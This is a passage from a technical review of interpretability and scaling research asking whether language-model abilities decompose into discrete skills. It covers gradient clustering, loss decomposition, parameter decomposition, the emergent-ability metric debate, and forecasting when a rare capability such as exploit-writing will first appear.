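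In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. Those three all involved picking out a first letter, so these exceptions may reflect a problem with that test.

Liu, Sun and colleagues did not count how often the tasks occur in the training data, so their result doesn't show that frequency determines the order in which tasks are learned. A shared order could come from similar task frequencies in different collections of text, differences in difficulty, or shared prerequisites. The injection experiments isolate the effect of frequency, but only for a few artificial tasks.

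They could predict the learning curve from the model's internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity at the last position of prompts that the model answered correctly to get a vector representing the task. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. They then hid the curve of one composite task at a time and estimated it from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The estimates explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in the hidden curves, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error in accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points, so composites share some difficulty that can't be seen in their parts. Because the vectors come from correct answers, the method needs a model that can already do the task at least some of the time. It can reconstruct when a skill developed, but it can't give advance warning of a skill that no available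 model has.

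## Searching for discrete skills inside trained models

Every experiment so far tested skills that researchers had listed in advance, either by building them into the data or by writing a test for each one. Such a list may not match the units in which a network learns. Several groups have therefore tried to infer the skills from a trained network or a record of its training.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

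Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to find discrete skills in trained models in the 2023 paper that introduced quanta. Their method, quanta discovery from gradients, compares the gradients of the loss on individual tokens. Each gradient has one number per parameter. Suppose a network uses the same internal module to continue "4, 5, 6" and "17, 18, 19". Adjusting that module would affect both predictions in similar ways, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. If two predictions rely on different modules, their gradients should hardly overlap.

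The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, predicts with a loss below 0.1. That means it gives the correct token a probability above 90%.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length one, so that only its direction matters.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs, and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1.
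4. Feed the similarities to a standard clustering algorithm that divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups, here 400.

They kept only well-predicted tokens because a model may have no mechanism for a token it predicts badly, and because they expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic more often. They also left out tokens that complete a three-token sequence seen earlier in the same text. The model can predict these tokens by copying, and they were hard to group together in early tests.

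Many of the groups, but not all, made sense to the researchers who read them. Most consisted of predictions of one particular token, usually in contexts that called for it for the same reason. A more abstract group consisted of continuations of number sequences, with varying answers. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", another contained predictions of the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and a third contained predictions of a noun that the story had already mentioned.

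The groups are weaker evidence for quanta than they look. The algorithm returns 400 groups however many skills the network has, even if it has none. It also puts each token in exactly one group, as if every prediction were monogenic. The error signal that training sends back through the network depends on the correct token, so unrelated mechanisms that predict the same word can produce similar gradients. This probably explains some of the grouping by answer.

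### Testing the method on known skills

The quantization hypothesis also predicts that a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes will be a line with slope −(α+1). For the Pythia models, whose parameter exponent α is 0.083, the predicted slope is about −1.08.

Group sizes depend on how many groups the algorithm has to make, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of groups. They then measured the slope along the outer edge of all the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000, and got −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the expected slope, but the test is loose. The measured slope corresponds to α = 0.24, nearly three times the expected value, and an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44.

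The sample is also small for the ranks used. If 10,000 tokens were spread over 1,000 quanta with the expected frequencies, quantum 100 would have about 12 tokens and quantum 1,000 about one. Leaving out tokens that the model can copy also removes what may be one of its most frequently used skills, and the frequencies of skills among easy tokens may not match those in the text as a whole.

Michaud and colleagues then tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the correct answer. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on 500 tasks with α = 0.4, collected 10,000 examples that it answered almost perfectly, and clustered the gradients in the same way. Examples from the same task had more similar gradients, on average, than examples from different tasks, so the gradients do carry information about skills. But the measured slope was about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4,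 which implies an α of about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

This error of 0.3 is larger than the suggested minimum uncertainty of 0.2, and it makes the language-model result harder to interpret. The method gave too flat a slope on the parity data. If it flattened the language model's slope by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.5, which is further from the predicted −1.08 than the measured value is. The bias may differ for the language model, though, because its gradients differ from those of a small parity network.

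Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on random vectors instead of gradients. The vectors were scattered around 1,000 centres, with group sizes that followed a known power law. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the curves sagged and then dropped suddenly, as the language model's had. The measured slopes rose and fell with the true ones but were off by about 0.2. They describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable", and they applied it only to small models.

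### Splitting the loss during training

Clustering the gradients of a finished model doesn't show when the model learned each skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for groups of tokens whose loss changed at the same time during training. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves doesn't work well when a token needs several skills, because its curve mixes several drops. They therefore also split each token's loss among different directions in which the parameters moved, a method they call POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation).

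At regular checkpoints during training, the method first finds the direction in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions it has already found. Along some of these directions the parameters only swing back and forth, so the method drops any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

The method then splits the change in each token's loss by direction. Over a short stretch of training, the change due to one direction is approximately the slope of the token's loss along that direction times the distance the parameters moved along it. For example, if the parameters move 0.01 along a direction where token A's loss has a slope of −5 and token B's has a slope of zero, A's loss falls by 0.05 and B's doesn't change. The method also adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives each token a separate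 loss curve for every direction.

Finally, for each direction, a clustering algorithm groups tokens with similar curves. The algorithm determines the number of groups and can leave tokens unassigned. A token can also belong to different groups for different directions, so the method doesn't require monogenic predictions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The network has to learn each digit position of the answer and how to carry. Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not the carrying. The table compares several ways of splitting the loss by the highest share of digits that needed a carry in any one cluster. The last column counts clusters whose curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened out.

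| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by the 50 largest parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Loss split along high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The 51% for the whole loss is about what chance would give. With random digits, 45% of sums carry into the tens place and 49.5% carry into the hundreds place. The 97% is far higher, but it comes from the best of many clusters drawn from up to 50 directions, whereas clustering the whole loss gives only one set of clusters. Random directions picked out carries nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from splitting the loss rather than from the choice of directions. That choice mattered much more for finding late breakthroughs.

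They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had a cluster of nouns that rename the noun before them and a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the loss on one cluster fell, the loss on the other tended to rise, usually by less. The geometry model of Liu and colleagues has the same kind of trade-off when skills outnumber parameters.

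The clusters' split loss changed suddenly while their ordinary loss was smooth. Whether these changes count as sudden learning depends on how meaningful the split is. Any smooth curve can be written as a sum of jagged ones, and a sharp drop along one direction may cancel against a rise along another without visibly changing the model's predictions. The definition of a breakthrough adds to the problem because it picks the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point. The strongest evidence is therefore the carry clusters, where the method found a skill that the researchers could check independently.

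The Wikipedia model had no such answer key. Its labels came from parts of speech, which Kangaslahti and colleagues refined by hand, so skills that don't correspond to grammatical patterns would have gone unnoticed. They consider the best choice of directions an open question, since one direction may combine several concepts. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations, which take a lot of computing resources for large models.

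### Rebuilding a small transformer from its training record

Minniti and colleagues went further and tried to build a working model from the units they found. They trained a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters to write numbers in English words, so that 42017 becomes "forty two thousand seventeen". They used 300 training numbers of one to six digits and saved the model's weights during training.

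For each predicted word, they estimated how much the changes to each layer's weights during each stretch of training had lowered the loss on that word. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient for that word and the gradient for the whole training set, multiplied by the learning rate. Each layer then has a table with a row for every predicted word and a column for every stretch of training.

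They then broke each table down into units. Each unit has a yes-or-no list of the words it helps to predict and a curve, never below zero, of how much it helped predict them in each stretch. The procedure adds one unit at a time to explain as much as possible of what is left, and stops when the next unit would account for less than 3% of the squared variation in the original table. This gave 13 units, five in the first layer and four in each of the other two. Three did nearly all their learning in the first stretch, and the rest appeared in separate bands between about step 250 and step 1,500.

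These units account for 53%, 53% and 45% of the squared variation in the three layers. A standard factorisation with the same number of components, but without the yes-or-no lists and the ban on negative values, accounts for 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the table's entries are negative, meaning that training made a prediction worse, and the units can't represent those. The method assumes all-or-nothing membership, and this assumption makes the fit considerably less accurate.

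To build a working model from the units, Minniti and colleagues gave each one a gate that switches it on or off for a given input, and three "writers" that add information to the network's running state. They also allowed a few channels for passing information from earlier units to later ones, and the final model had four. They trained this model to reproduce what each layer of the original did at 200 checkpoints.

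| | Original transformer | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29,196 | 10,432 |
| Next word correct | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Whole number name correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The rebuilt model has 35.7% of the original's parameters and predicts the same next word as it 84.7% of the time. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would both be right on the same word about 80% of the time, so most of the agreement only reflects that both have learned the task. The rebuilt model's extra errors also add up over a whole name, which it gets right less than half the time.

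Its advantage is that people can read it. Minniti and colleagues matched each gate and writer to a simple description, such as "comes after the word hundred", and tested the descriptions on new numbers, giving a score of 1 when a part was active on exactly the words that fit its description. Of the 39 writers, 23 scored above 0.7 on the words for which their unit was switched on, and one that signals the end of the name scored 0.99. Only 6 of the 13 gates scored at least 0.7. Deleting all four message channels lowered the rebuilt model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so that model relies on them to some extent.

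No writer had a clear role in handling zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original transformer also made its largest errors there. The researchers then wrote a short program for naming numbers, converted it into a model with 20 units, and used that model's internal signals as extra training targets for a new, ten-layer transformer. Its accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose from 62% to 89%. This result is useful, but it doesn't confirm the 13 units extracted from the original network, because the researchers wrote the 20 units themselves.

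The order in which units appeared agreed with their theory that a network first learns the skills with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Later units tended to apply to fewer words and involve more parts of the network. The rank correlation between that ratio and learning time was between −0.74 and −0.78 at stopping thresholds of 1%, 3% and 5%. But all three values come from the same training run, and the measure of complexity is only approximate.

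Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that number naming follows a compact procedure they knew beforehand, and that they have not tested the method on natural language or large language models. They also say that the message channels are not a unique description of the original network's circuits. On harder tasks, researchers would have to check that the units stay the same across runs and that changes to the rebuilt model have the same effects as changes to the original.

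### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the original network's weights into parts, so it doesn't need a replacement model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if gradient descent writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each prediction should need as few of them as possible. Removing the parts that a prediction doesn't need should leave the prediction unchanged.

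*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on three toy models, using gradients to estimate which parts each input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead trained a second network to predict how much each part matters. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) is closer to gradient clustering. It describes each example's gradient as a combination of a few directions, so an example can use several skills at once. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method recovered one direction per feature. Shifting the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs with that direction's feature, and a large enough shift switched off the feature's computation.

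The method now works on a small language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts that each read one direction of the network's activity and write another. They made 38,912 parts available, of which the method used about 10,000 overall and 205 for an average token. In four runs, including this one, they varied the number available over an eightfold range, and the number in use, counted slightly differently for this comparison, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This stability is an advantage over the gradient clustering of Michaud and colleagues, in which the researchers choose the number of groups.

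To check which parts a token needs, Bushnaq and colleagues weaken the others in random combinations, and also search for the most damaging combination. Random weakening raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the loss the original model had after 27% of its training compute. The deliberate search did far more damage, making the predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps, in the same units as the loss. The parts that the method marks as unneeded can therefore still matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit small leftover effects of inactive parts, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

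These parts are probably smaller than skills. In one layer alone, six of them respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. Predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >" uses well over a hundred, if the explanation has to hold up under adversarial weakening. Counting how often each part is needed would therefore not directly measure the skill frequencies in the quantization hypothesis. The decomposition also describes a finished network and doesn't show when it learned each part. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of the parts it strengthens or weakens, which would allow researchers to follow how the parts develop.

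### What a convincing discovery would need

If the skills are real, repeating the search on the same network with different random choices should find the same ones, and a second network trained on the same text should have mostly the same ones, with similar frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposition of the same language model several times with different random seeds. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between each part and its best match in another run averaged 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. Combining the parts into larger components raised the average only to 0.32. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, since a network may allow many that are equally faithful.

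If that is right, comparing the parts' weights is too strict a test. Two decompositions could divide the weights differently and still agree on which tokens need the same skill, which is what the quanta model requires. A search would also have to recover known skill frequencies in artificial data much more accurately than gradient clustering did before its estimates for real text could be trusted much.

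Researchers should also be able to remove a skill on its own. If continuing a number sequence is one quantum, disabling it in the original network should return the loss on those tokens to its level before the network learned the skill and leave unrelated predictions unchanged. Skills that build on the missing one would also suffer, as in hierarchical sparse parity, so the test requires knowing roughly which skills depend on which. Michaud and colleagues read their groups but didn't try to disable them, and Minniti and colleagues made their deletions in the rebuilt model.

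Bushnaq and colleagues came closest in a language model, by editing one of the six emoticon parts so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but also affected other text. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disrupted nearby text less but text elsewhere more. They had picked emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal only with them, so most skills would probably be harder to isolate.

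The test can be stricter on multitask sparse parity, because the experimenter knows every task. In a network that has learned all 500 tasks, disabling the parts that perform task 40 should raise the loss on that task back to one bit and leave the loss on the other 499 at zero.

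## Do language-model capabilities decompose into discrete, independent skills?

Researchers who search a network for its skills assume that such skills exist and are discrete, independent and separately located. A skill is discrete if a network either has it or lacks it. Skills are independent if learning one neither requires nor disturbs another, and separately located if each occupies its own part of the network. The loss formula of the quanta model doesn't require separate location, but Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, which suggests that each quantum has its own location.

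The evidence suggests that some language-model skills are discrete, but it goes against the idea that skills are independent or located in separate individual neurons. Researchers still build on the discrete-skill model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more tasks from the same parameters and data, assuming that each token uses exactly one task.

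### The loss on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside their embeddings, on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law. The largest model did not fit this power law, and the researchers left it out when they measured the exponent.

In multitask sparse parity, the loss on an example is either about one bit or about zero, so the distribution of losses has two peaks. The Pythia losses have no second peak. Losses near zero are the most common, and larger models have more of them, but they add almost nothing to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

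The missing peak rules out only the simplest version of the quanta model. Even all-or-nothing skills would produce a wide spread of losses, because many tokens are impossible to predict with certainty and the loss before a skill is learned depends on how good a crude guess is. Following the same token across model sizes is a better test. The loss on some tokens drops at one size and hardly changes elsewhere, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes.

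Michaud and colleagues interpret the single drops as monogenic tokens, whose prediction depends on one skill, and the gradual declines as polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several. For example, to predict "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is", a network might learn that a name is likely, then that the name should be a city, and then which city. If each of these skills multiplied the probability of "Lima" by eight, the loss on that token would fall from 9 bits to 6, then 3, then 0. If 90 skills each saved a tenth of a bit instead, the loss would appear to fall smoothly.

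They raise the main objection to this reading themselves, conceding that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. They say the idea that everything a model learns is discrete is probably their riskiest assumption. Even the clean single drops are uncertain, because there was only one training run per size and chance could have produced some of the drops.

A single token's loss curve can't refute the claim that the token is polygenic (affected by several quanta), because enough small steps can approximate any falling curve. The claim becomes testable if it limits the number of quanta per token or links tokens to one another. If thousands of tokens share a quantum, their losses should step down at the same moment in training, and disabling the quantum should undo all those gains together. If the steps did not coincide, or if finer measurements kept splitting them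 into smaller ones, there would be no discrete quanta to count.

Wang and colleagues measured at a much larger scale, and their results look more favourable to single steps. They followed individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted one S-curve to each token's loss. They then replaced every token's drop with the same average drop, shifted to the time when the model learned that token. The sum of these copies closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model. The model learned tokens from books and web pages early and tokens from code late, and it learned frequent tokens before rare ones.

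This is good evidence that learning is staggered, but weaker evidence that it is discrete. The fit gives every token exactly one transition, so it can't show how many a token has. When learning times are spread this widely, the total loss also depends little on the shape of each drop. The multilinear model gives the same power law whether its skills are learned abruptly or gradually.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

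Some abilities may appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) assumes that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. At a loss of ℓ, the model gives the correct token probability e^(−ℓ). If a task requires L correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−ℓL), which is near zero while ℓ is much larger than 1/L and reaches about 37% when ℓ equals 1/L.

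Suppose that an answer has ten steps, and that the loss per step halves with each tenfold increase in model size:

| Relative model size | Loss per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 7.1 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 8.4 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 9.2 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 9.6 | 65% |

The number of correct steps rises gradually. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would usually get none completely right, and a researcher who tested only the first and fourth models would see the score rise from 0% to 42%.

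Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four OpenAI models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of fully correct answers jumped as the models got larger. But when they counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

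They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance under the second rule disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the predicted probabilities.

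They conclude only that some of the reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible. All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice, since one mistake in a ten-step calculation usually gives a wrong answer. But a jump in that score is weak evidence of how the network learned the steps.

Other researchers replied that some jumps survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements and two translation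 tasks as cases where the discontinuity remained after the metric was changed.

The survey also objects to the numerical test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the total rise in a score by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is below their threshold, although the score plainly jumps at the last step.

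*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that emergence concerns what a network has learned, so the choice of metric can't settle questions about it and researchers have to look at how the network's internal representations changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise recommends checking whether a claimed ability persists when the metric, prompt or subset of the data changes, and whether researchers can find an internal mechanism for it.

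### What a network learns while its loss is flat

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked inside transformers they had trained on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and graph search. For six of the tasks, the best loss at each compute budget stayed flat or improved slowly over a wide range of budgets, then fell quickly. All-or-nothing scoring could not have produced these drops, because they measured cross-entropy loss.

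To see what happened before the loss dropped, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. For addition, one such quantity was the carry from one digit to the next. The probes could predict the carry, at least for the early digits, while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call such quantities quiet features.

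They then erased individual features from the network's activity and measured the loss:

| Task | Erased feature | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after a random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry | 8 × 10^(−10) | 0.031 | 8 × 10^(−10) |
| 16-bit addition | next bit of the first number | 8 × 10^(−10) | 7 × 10^(−10) | 9 × 10^(−10) |
| 32-bit addition | next bit of the first number | 1 × 10^(−10) | 0.79 | 4 × 10^(−5) |
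| 16-bit multiplication | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |

The network relied on only some of the features. The addition tests erased the carry from networks that had already solved the task, so they show that the carry matters in the finished network, but not that the version learned during the plateau later made the loss fall. Many quiet features became harder to read after the transition, which may mean that the networks had replaced them with something else.

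These results suggest that the jumps in the loss are real but that the skills are not indivisible. Addition consists of parts, and the network learns some of them before they improve its predictions. The parts did not always appear in the order the standard algorithm needs them, and some appeared together. Similarly, the relevant weights in the stripped-down parity network grow throughout the plateau.

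### The same skill in different training runs

Training the same network many times from different random starting weights is a more direct test of discreteness. At network sizes where success is uncertain, the runs should split into two groups if the skill is all-or-nothing, and cluster around a single value if it grows gradually.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. All the smallest networks failed. Above a minimum size, some runs succeeded while others stayed near zero accuracy, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with width. The successful and failed runs also remained separate under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

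They found a similar split on MMLU. They took Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the share of exam questions:

- At 5%, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format.
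- At 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing.
- Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

The larger model did this consistently at 10%. The skill that separates the groups is therefore mostly the answer format, which may also explain some of the jumps other studies report on MMLU.

Michaud and colleagues had suggested checking whether a token's loss, averaged over several seeds, falls smoothly. But in the addition experiment, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size even though individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution, not just the average. Zhao and colleagues also found that the training loss formed a single smooth cluster across seeds. This would happen with either a smooth process or thousands of all-or-nothing skills whose random differences cancel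 in the sum.

Both experiments differ from ordinary pre-training, since one tests answers longer than any in the training data and the other repairs a damaged model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports similar randomness in Pythia models trained in the usual way, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model must continue a sequence that runs from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. Every model with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this by the end of training, while some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

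The probability of the correct token jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, as several attention heads learned which earlier positions to attend to. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the ability. The researchers then trained small transformers on a parity-like task with a known correct attention pattern. Biasing attention towards that pattern almost eliminated the plateau, so the delay came mainly from learning where to attend.

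If chance decides when a run learns a skill, the skill's frequency can determine the average time at which it is learned but can't fix the order in which skills are learned. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the loss on a given token fell at similar times in three runs with different seeds, which they illustrate with selected tokens from a much larger model. Timing may become more regular as models grow, or it may be regular for common patterns of language and random for skills that depend on several attention heads working together.

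### Skills that need other skills

A skill's frequency is a poor guide to when a network will learn it if the skill builds on another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues built an extreme case by letting several control bits of multitask sparse parity be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the bits of the active tasks. They used four tasks, each with four of 64 bits, so combining all four gives a parity of 16 bits.

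There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks trained only on the composite still failed after 2 billion examples. When the data also included the four simple tasks, most networks succeeded, usually within 200 million examples. The composite made up a fifth of this broader data, so if learning depended only on how often a task appears, the networks trained only on the composite should have done better.

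The networks probably compute the four small parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second. As this explanation predicts, fewer networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite (19 of 40, compared with 27 of 40 with two), and those that did took much longer. Nam and colleagues argue that staged training keeps skills from competing for the same neurons, but a composite would still depend on its parts.

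Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know whether real skills depend on each other so strongly. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. In the ten language models that Liu, Sun and colleagues followed, composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components, which is consistent with the composite tasks depending on the components but doesn't prove it.

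### Skills spread across neurons

The same study tested whether different skills use different neurons by trying to remove some skills and keep others. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They ranked the neurons by how much deleting each one changed the loss on the first family's composite, then deleted the least important. If the families used different neurons, this would remove the network's ability to do the second family's tasks and leave its ability on the first intact.

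Deleting neurons quickly degraded the first composite, but 1,000 further training steps restored much of it. After the heaviest deletion from which the first composite could recover, further training could often restore some of the second as well. The networks had therefore mixed the two families. The amount of mixing depended on the random seed, and in some runs the deletion removed the second family.

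Networks can separate their skills if training encourages it. Michaud and colleagues trained a network for 10,000 more steps on the first composite, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons without harming performance on the first composite, and could not restore performance on the second however many they deleted.

A similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, aimed to delete parts of the network while keeping its ability to predict Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the experiment revealed no separate set of Python neurons.

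This is limited evidence against skills having separate locations, because predicting Python requires many skills, and some of them, such as copying names and matching brackets, are also needed for other kinds of text. A single small skill could still have its own location. The experiment also used a simple method for choosing what to delete and didn't measure how much of the model's other knowledge survived. Parameter decomposition looks for directions in the weights instead of whole neurons, so it could find a separate mechanism even if every neuron takes part in many skills.

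### Theories without discrete skills

Several theories derive power laws without discrete skills. Kernel theories treat the network as comparing new inputs with training examples by a fixed measure of similarity. This measure splits the problem into separate patterns, called eigenmodes, some much easier to learn than others. The network learns each eigenmode gradually, and if the eigenmodes' strengths follow suitable power laws, so does the total error. Michaud and colleagues note the parallel with their own model, which sums the error over quanta instead of eigenmodes.

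Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory explains power-law scaling without assuming a list of patterns. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional region by dividing the region into N pieces. The distance between neighbouring pieces shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the error is a power of that distance, so it also falls as a power of N. The exponent is smaller in magnitude when the data have more dimensions.

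Abilities could also come from a few broad capacities that many tasks share. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that researchers can break down some supposedly emergent abilities into memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Each capacity might improve smoothly, while the ability to do a task that needs a certain level of all of them appears suddenly. This would explain jumps in benchmark scores, but not why the loss follows a power law.

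The exponent of the loss curve isn't enough to distinguish these theories, or even to determine the order in which a network learns its skills. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) analyses a network that learns separate directions, ranked by importance, but may skip some and return to them later. Suppose that the importance of direction j falls as j^(−1.6), and that the number of directions learned before the first gap grows as the budget to the power 0.25. The loss exponent can then lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on which directions the network has learned beyond that gap.

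Interventions, such as adding training examples of one skill, can distinguish the theories better. If skills are independent, that skill should arrive earlier and the others should hardly change. If skills share capacities, performance should improve on other tasks that draw on the same capacity. If the model behaves like a kernel with fixed features, performance should improve gradually on similar inputs and no new internal features should form. The quiet features and the sudden attention patterns are evidence against fixed features, at least for the tasks in those experiments, although a kernel might still describe much of the average loss.

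Repeated runs of the same size would also help. A smooth theory predicts that they differ only slightly on any given token, but if skills are all-or-nothing, some runs should succeed on certain tokens where others fail. Zhao and colleagues found such splits on tasks they had picked because they expected sudden improvement. Measuring a random sample of ordinary tokens the same way would show how much of the total loss comes from all-or-nothing skills.

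## Forecasting when a rare capability will appear

If the frequency of a skill determines when a network learns it, a developer could predict when a capability will appear before any model has it. Michaud and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that this could work if someone can estimate how often the skill would help prediction in the training text. They did not try it on a real capability. Nam and colleagues made such forecasts, but for parity tasks whose frequencies they had set.

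### The recipe

The quanta model implies three steps:

1. Estimate p, the share of training tokens that a model would predict better if it had the skill.
2. Find the threshold τ, the number of such tokens a model needs, from skills that earlier models have already learned.
3. Divide one by the other. The skill should appear after about τ/p training tokens.

Suppose a developer's models needed 100 billion tokens of training to learn a skill that helps with one token in a million. The threshold is then 100,000 useful tokens. If writing a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer) helps with one token in 100 million, a model should learn to do it after about 10 trillion tokens. The 100,000-token threshold corresponds to the 800 examples per parity task in Nam and colleagues' networks. Forecasting the necessary network size would require a second constant,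 like their four neurons per task.

The first step is harder than it looks, because text about hacking is not the same as text that a hacking skill helps to predict. A model can predict most of a news story about a data breach without being able to write an exploit. A programmer's question about a crash may contain no security vocabulary, yet predicting the answer may require the same understanding of computer memory that writing an exploit does. Counting documents can also miss a skill entirely. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

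Measuring p properly means comparing, token by token, the loss of a model that has the skill with the loss of one that lacks it. This requires a model that already has the skill, so the method can't help anyone training the first such model.

### How far off the forecast could be

The forecast is τ/p, so a threefold error in p changes it by a factor of three. If the useful tokens can't be counted, the alternative is to guess the skill's rank k and estimate its frequency from the power law. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in their own estimate of the frequency exponent, made from gradient clusters, at 0.2 or more. At rank one million, an error of 0.2 changes k^(−(α+1)) by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16.

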